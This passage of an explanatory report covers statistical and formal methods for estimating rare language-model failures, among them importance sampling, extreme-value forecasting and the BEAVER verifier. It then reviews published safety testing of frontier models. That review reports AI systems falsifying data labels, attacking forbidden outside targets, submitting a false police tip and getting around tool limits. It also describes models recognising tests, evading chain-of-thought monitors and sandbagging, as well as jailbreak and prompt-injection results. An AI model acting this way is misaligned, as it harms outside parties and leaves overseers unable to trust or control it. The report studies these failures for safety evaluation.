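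All these experiments concern a single token from a very small model. Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole replies from models with up to 8 billion parameters, as well as Phi-4. They made an unsafe version of a model by adding a vector to its internal values that made refusals less likely. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

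That comparison can't confirm the much smaller probabilities in the same paper, one of which is 5 × 10⁻¹². When the failure rate is far below one in 10,000, a run of 10,000 ordinary replies will usually contain no failures, and Angell and colleagues left such requests out of the comparison. Their method could also miss a kind of harm that the original model produces occasionally but the unsafe version hardly ever does. A low estimate is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, which comes with examples of harmful replies.

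### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A developer may test a thousand queries before release and then receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use the test queries to predict how bad the worst of the later ones will be. They use each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be one in 10,000 even if every tested reply was harmless, so it gives information that a count of failures does not.

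Their forecast relies on a regularity from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, they assume that

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where C and k are constants. They estimate both from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extrapolate. Suppose Q is about 10⁻⁷ at n = 100 and 0.0003 at n = 1,000, so that −ln Q falls from 16 to 8. It should then fall to 4 at 10,000 queries and 2 at 100,000, which gives elicitation probabilities of about 2 and 14 per cent. A behaviour that testers would almost never see in a thousand queries would become fairly easy to trigger somewhere among 100,000.

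Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, it came within a factor of ten 86 per cent of the time.

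Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because a single forward pass is enough to calculate it, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled at least 100 replies per query and checked each for a key term. The average error fell to 0.17, equivalent to a factor of 1.5. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when some query's elicitation probability would pass one half. They say repeated sampling may require too much computation for regular use. Angell and colleagues propose importance sampling to reduce it.

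Angell and colleagues also used 30 per cent of their 7,725 paraphrased requests to forecast the worst-case risk for the rest, and report that the forecasts were reliable. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request in the second group closely resembled requests in the first, which made the task easier than predicting what new users will ask.

Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the size of their test set. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but nobody has checked, and at that scale the trend may depart from the straight line they fitted to ten points. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so the forecast, like the rule of three, fails if attackers adapt to the model.

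### BEAVER's bounds on a single prompt

For a given prompt, a language model calculates the exact probability of every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the exact probability of that reply. Sampling alone doesn't use this information. If a tester finds two distinct harmful replies with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the model's chance of giving a harmful reply to that prompt is at least 0.03, with no statistical error. Nazeri and colleagues compute lower bounds this way and steer the search towards harmful replies. The bounds remain valid even if the steering works badly, but they can prove only that a prompt is dangerous, not that it is safe.

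BEAVER, a verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues first released in December 2025 and revised in November 2026, computes both upper and lower bounds. It needs a checker, a program that accepts or rejects any finished reply. BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies, starting from an empty reply, and each branch adds a token. At every step, it takes the most probable reply in the tree that it hasn't yet processed. If that reply is unfinished, one forward pass gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which become new branches. If it is finished, BEAVER runs the checker on it.

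The lower bound on the probability of an acceptable reply is the total probability of the replies accepted so far. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the replies rejected so far. The gap between the bounds is the probability of the replies still unresolved, so both bounds are correct whenever the search stops.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that responds with a computer command when asked to list files. The checker rejects any command containing "rm" (delete), "chmod" (change permissions) or the name of the system's password file. The search stops when no unresolved item has a probability above a tolerance ε, here 0.08.

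| Most probable item | Probability | Action | Forward passes so far | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty reply | 1.00 | expand | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| "ls", unfinished | 0.60 | expand | 2 | 0 to 1 |
| "ls -la", unfinished | 0.36 | expand | 3 | 0 to 1 |
| "ls -la", finished | 0.30 | accept | 3 | 0.30 to 1 |
| "ls", finished | 0.18 | accept | 3 | 0.48 to 1 |
| four more expansions and one acceptance | 0.15 to 0.10 | | 7 | 0.58 to 1 |
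| "rm -rf /home", unfinished | 0.09 | expand | 8 | 0.58 to 1 |
| "rm -rf /home", finished | 0.09 | reject | 8 | 0.58 to 0.91 |

After eight forward passes, the chance of an acceptable command is certainly between 58 and 91 per cent. With this checker, no later token can make a command containing "rm" acceptable, so rejecting "rm" and "chmod" as soon as they appear would save three passes and lower the upper bound to 83 per cent.

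The number of forward passes has a simple limit. Consider all unfinished replies of exactly five tokens. The model can produce only one of them at a time, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and fewer than 1/ε of them can each have a probability above ε. The same holds for every other length. If replies have at most L tokens, BEAVER therefore needs at most about

$$\frac{L}{\varepsilon}$$

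forward passes. For L = 32 and ε = 0.001, that is 32,000. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no method that expands one unfinished reply per pass can reach the same tolerance with fewer passes than BEAVER.

The limit doesn't include the number of parameters, so each pass takes more compute in a larger model, but the model doesn't necessarily need more passes. However, ε is a tolerance for each individual reply, so the final bounds can be much further apart than ε. If a model always chose between two equally likely tokens and never stopped before the twentieth, BEAVER with ε = 0.001 would expand 1,023 unfinished replies and stop at a length of ten tokens, where each reply has a probability just below 0.001. It wouldn't have finished any replies, so the bounds would still be 0 and 1.

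### What BEAVER established

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. For each task they used 300 prompts, each combining an ordinary benchmark request with instructions designed to provoke a violation. They called a prompt risky if BEAVER proved the chance of an acceptable reply was below 90 per cent, safe if it proved the chance was at least 90 per cent, and open if it proved neither.

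| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open | Average forward passes, toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 560 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 595 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 447 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 579 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 511 |

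The 70-billion-parameter model needed slightly fewer passes than the 4-billion-parameter one. With 32 prompts running at once, each took about two minutes, and each set of 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor (two for the largest model). These are by far the largest language models covered here for which anyone has proved a property of the output. Each proof covers only one prompt, whereas a robustness proof covers a whole region of inputs.

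On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did, with 4.4 times fewer forward passes. The sampling method also had to prove its results, so it added up the exact probabilities of the distinct replies it drew. A tester who accepts a small chance of error can do much better with samples. If 10 of 20 random replies are toxic, the true rate is almost certainly above 10 per cent, and 20 replies of 32 tokens take only 640 passes. For prompts this clearly risky, BEAVER's advantage over ordinary statistics is certainty and repeatability more than speed.

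The 90 per cent threshold matters even more for rare failures, because a prompt that counts as safe under it could still produce a violation one time in ten. Proving a rate below one in a million would require BEAVER to resolve all but a millionth of the total probability, and its bounds are far looser than that. For insecure code from Qwen3-4B, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 increased the average number of passes from 219 to 6,126 but narrowed the average gap between the bounds only from 0.39 to 0.15. If the gap kept shrinking at that pace, reaching one in a million would take about 25 more tenfold reductions in ε, each requiring at least five times as many passes as the last. To save memory, BEAVER also discards the least likely tokens and counts them as unresolved, which alone left an average gap of about 0.02.

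Long replies make the problem worse because their probability is spread over more possibilities. The tests capped replies at 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks, while a chatbot's answer may have hundreds. For reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the chains and applied BEAVER only to the short answers that followed. The proof is exact for each sampled chain but doesn't cover the others.

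BEAVER's bounds on how often a model's replies are acceptable also depend on the checker. For toxic text, the checker was a classifier that rejects a reply if any part of it scores at least 0.5 for toxicity, so a harmful reply that the classifier misses counts as acceptable. The bounds hold for replies sampled at temperature 1, and computing them requires the model's token probabilities, which outside testers of a closed model may not have.

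Wadhwa and colleagues again used sampling to generalise beyond the prompts they tested. They found 279 of 300 prompts risky on toxic text for Llama-3.3-70B, and calculated with 95 per cent confidence that at least 89 per cent of all prompts constructed in the same way are risky. Showing that risky prompts are rare would be much harder. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one prompt in a million is risky, they would need about 3 million prompts by the rule of three, and BEAVER would have to prove every one safe. At the speed of the toxicity tests, this would take one processor nearly five months, and the result would apply only to prompts drawn from the same distribution.

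## What the published testing of large models shows

Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied a model released in September 2026, gives detailed figures on how much testing several groups did. The tests look for failures and count how often they occur. None of them formally proves anything about the model or measures how much of its internal structure the testing exercised.

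### The testing of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI and several outside groups tested the model. The outside groups included Gray Swan, which builds automated attacks on AI systems; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems; and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

| Test | Tester | Amount of testing | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks in five categories | OpenAI | about 400 prompts per category | developer's own | 91.5 to 98.3% refused |
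| Automated search for new jailbreaks | OpenAI | 200,000 processor-hours in one measured part | chain of thought and internal safeguard policies | new jailbreaks found and mitigated |
| Simulated coding work | OpenAI | 54,218 tasks | developer's own | 34 flags for serious misbehaviour |
| Malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | Gray Swan | 1,810 attacks, 15 attempts per scenario | version with safeguards | 8.5% success |
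| Search for jailbreaks | four private organisations | not stated | testing interface that shows which safeguard blocked a request | none that met OpenAI's criteria |
| Deception and sabotage | Apollo Research | six environments, with 30,000 runs of one task | three days, two with visible chain of thought | false data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, none in 20,000 control runs |
| Simulated cybersecurity exercises | AISI | 999 runs of one scenario | visible chain of thought | attacks on outside targets in 62 runs |

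The figure of 400 prompts is an estimate based on the width of OpenAI's confidence intervals. For a smaller model in the same family, the company reports that 85.8 per cent of one set of attacks failed, with an interval from 81.8 to 88.9 per cent. A test of about 400 prompts would give an interval of that width. By the rule of three, even if all 400 attacks failed, the success rate of similar attacks could still be as high as 0.75 per cent.

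The automated search was by far the largest effort with a reported computing time. OpenAI's figure is equivalent to 23 years on one A100, an older data-centre graphics processor, or about six weeks on 200 of them. If each processor sustained 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, the total would be 7.2 × 10²² FLOPs. That is about 28 times as much computation as a 500-step gradient attack on 200 requests to a dense trillion-parameter model, but only 0.06 per cent of what is needed to train such a model on 20 trillion tokens. The real total was larger, because the estimate leaves out the models that wrote the attacks and covers only part of the search.

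OpenAI doesn't disclose how many parameters Astra has, so nobody outside the company can work out how many replies those hours produced. It also doesn't state how many hours human experts spent or how many attacks the four private organisations tried. It doesn't mention giving any outside tester the model's weights or gradients, which a direct gradient attack requires.

Other developers also rely on testing. Google (2026) describes its approach in general terms as scaled evaluations (large sets of test cases) and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures). Anthropic's 319-page *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as summarised by Digital Applied (2026), reports tests with 200 attempts per scenario.

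Of the methods described earlier, the testing of Astra used adversarial search, adversarial training and random sampling. In OpenAI's account, "coverage" refers to how much prohibited behaviour a jailbreak makes possible, not to neurons. The company also uses classifiers that check the model's internal values for signs of harmful content while it writes, but these don't count which internal states the tests have reached. The absence of proofs is unsurprising, since the largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters.

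### How failure rates rise with attempts

A failure rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. Gray Swan's 8.5 per cent is an estimate of how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios. Suppose every attempt in every scenario had the same chance p of success, independently of the others. Then

$$1-(1-p)^{15} = 0.085,$$

which gives p = 0.59 per cent. After 100 attempts, the success rate would be 45 per cent. But suppose instead that 8.5 per cent of scenarios fail at the first attempt and the rest never fail. The rate after 100 attempts would still be 8.5 per cent. A single figure for 15 attempts can't distinguish between these cases, so a tester needs results at several numbers of attempts to predict what a persistent attacker could do.

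Digital Applied reports that attacks that adapt to the model during coding tasks have a success rate of 0.41 per cent against Claude Fable 5, alongside a figure of 200 attempts per scenario. How robust this makes the model depends on how the rate is defined. If it is the success rate after all 200 attempts, the model is very robust in these tests. If it is the rate for each attempt, and attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker who makes 200 has a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

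Repeated attempts also change estimates of what a model can do. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra ten long cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI reports that the average success rate was 59 per cent, but Astra solved nine of the ten at least once. The average is more useful for judging how reliably the model could help a defender, while the number solved at least once is more relevant to what an attacker with time to spare could achieve.

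Ordinary accuracy can also fall when a test requires the model to answer a question correctly on every try. Suppose a model has a 97 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, independently on each try. It will answer about 86 per cent of questions correctly on all five tries, because 0.97⁵ is about 0.86. If it instead always fails on the same 3 per cent of questions, the score stays at 97 per cent. A score from single tries is the same in both cases, so it does not show whether the model answers some questions correctly only some of the time.

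Rare failures can take many runs to detect. In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, or 0.17 per cent. At that rate, a test with 100 runs would have had an 84 per cent chance of finding no falsification. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so 100 runs were enough to detect the problem. As models improve, the same number of runs therefore provides less information about the failures that remain.

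### What narrow tests missed

Repeating a test shows little about situations the test doesn't include. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol extremely difficult hacking exercises, with two tempting but forbidden targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those targets in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result is limited evidence about other tasks, and AISI's findings support the warning. AISI also used difficult cybersecurity exercises, but in its simulation the internet appeared to be accessible by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of AISI's 499 runs, or 12 per cent.

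The instructions in those 499 runs didn't mention whether the internet was off limits. When AISI ruled it out more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs, a 30-fold reduction that required essentially no additional computation. AISI simulated every outside system, so the attacks harmed nobody.

The four private organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own search, with access to the model's chain of thought and internal policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software attacks. OpenAI then added mitigations and continued testing. The two efforts may also have differed in scale, timing and definition of success, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. But the results do show that several specialist teams can all miss jailbreaks that exist.

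Some failures during testing reached real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models running commands on an outside server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching restricted data and getting around limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier that year.

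According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a police page for tips about an unsolved homicide. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. The model sent an invented tip dated 18 July. The police system marked it as spam, and nobody investigated it. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

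This failure came from a missing specification and slow monitoring, not a lack of computing power. Adding "do not submit forms" to the instructions would probably have prevented this case, but a list of prohibited actions can always miss something. A broader rule, such as "do not affect anyone outside the test", would cover more but is much harder to check automatically. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

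In the earlier incidents, a test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later search of the company's records. A random sample of a million transcripts would almost certainly have missed all four incidents. All four came from tests built by the same partner, so checking that partner's network settings would have taken far less work than reading millions of transcripts.

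### When a model recognises a test

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. This is doubtful when the model can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Developers look for it by reading the model's chain of thought for remarks about graders, simulations or monitoring.

Suppose a model never misbehaves on tasks it identifies as tests but misbehaves on 2 per cent of all others. If it identifies half of the test cases, the measured failure rate will be 1 per cent. If it identifies 99 per cent of them, the measured rate will be 0.02 per cent, a hundredth of the rate in use. Running more cases will make the estimate more precise but will not bring it closer to 2 per cent. Neither the rule of three nor the forecasts of Jones and colleagues can correct for this, because both assume that the model behaves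 the same way on test cases and real ones.

Apollo found signs of awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour provided no substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by using real work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn, with a language model simulating the tool results. Another model then had to pick the original from pairs of original and simulated work. It chose Astra's simulated version 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

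In this simulation, 0.063 per cent of Astra's tasks were flagged for serious misbehaviour, compared with 0.135 per cent of Sol's. Astra showed signs of recognising that it was being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of tasks and Sol in 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still received 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This supports the claim that Astra behaves better than Sol, but it is weaker evidence for Astra's absolute failure rate, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

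Astra is also better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. When OpenAI asked it to follow rules such as avoiding certain words, it complied 60.9 per cent of the time in chains of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also told Astra to score badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought detected this in fewer than 11 per cent of cases. The experiment doesn't show that Astra would underperform by choice, but it does mean that a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence that the model tried its best.

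Evaluation awareness appears to be growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI found more signs of it in the next version than in GPT-6 Astra, along with better evasion of chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He expects future versions to be aware of every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course. Two versions are too few to establish his prediction, but the findings already make a low failure rate in an obviously artificial test hard to interpret.

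Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. If Astra attacked AISI's simulated targets because it had worked out that they were fake, the results overstate the risk to real ones. AISI says it is unclear whether this happened and has begun follow-up experiments. One useful check is to change how real the situation appears and run the model again. Anthropic did this with a transcript from one of its incidents, adding clearer signs that the situation was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions, so belief in a simulation doesn't fully explain its behavior in that case.

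### Limits of computation, time and access

More computation would help testers find rare failures by letting them run more cases, and it would also help with monitoring. A dense trillion-parameter model would need 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to process 10,000 tokens from each of 481 million transcripts, about 8 per cent of the computation for training such a model on 20 trillion tokens. A developer can reduce this computation by using a smaller model to select transcripts for closer examination, but the smaller model may miss some of the failures.

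Time also limits testing. Apollo did 30,000 runs in three days, or 10,000 a day. At that pace, the 3 million runs without a failure needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a million would take 300 days. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared 75 days after the one for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 appeared 84 days after the one for Claude Fable 5. Results for an old version don't automatically apply to a new one. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found declines in jailbreak resistance in the GPT-6.2 models and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

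Individual tests are also getting longer. OpenAI tested whether Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser, with experts supervising but not helping. The model first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some protections, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. It needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release.

Longer tasks also require more human work to prepare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models it was about an hour in March 2025. Testers have to pay people to do a task to learn how long it takes. If three experts each attempted 100 tasks of 20 hours, the work would take 6,000 hours, or about three working years. If the time horizon doubled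 every four months, the human work needed for each task of that length would increase eightfold in a year.

The kind of access a tester has can change the result even when the number of cases stays the same. Astra scored 63 per cent on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised its score to 90 per cent, so its real ability could lie anywhere between those figures. Testers can narrow the range by using a version trained not to refuse, and OpenAI provided one to SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. In AISI's long cybersecurity runs, summaries of the model's reasoning were missing in up to 80 per cent of cases, and AISI didn't complete its tests of whether monitors could catch misbehaviour when the model works as an agent.
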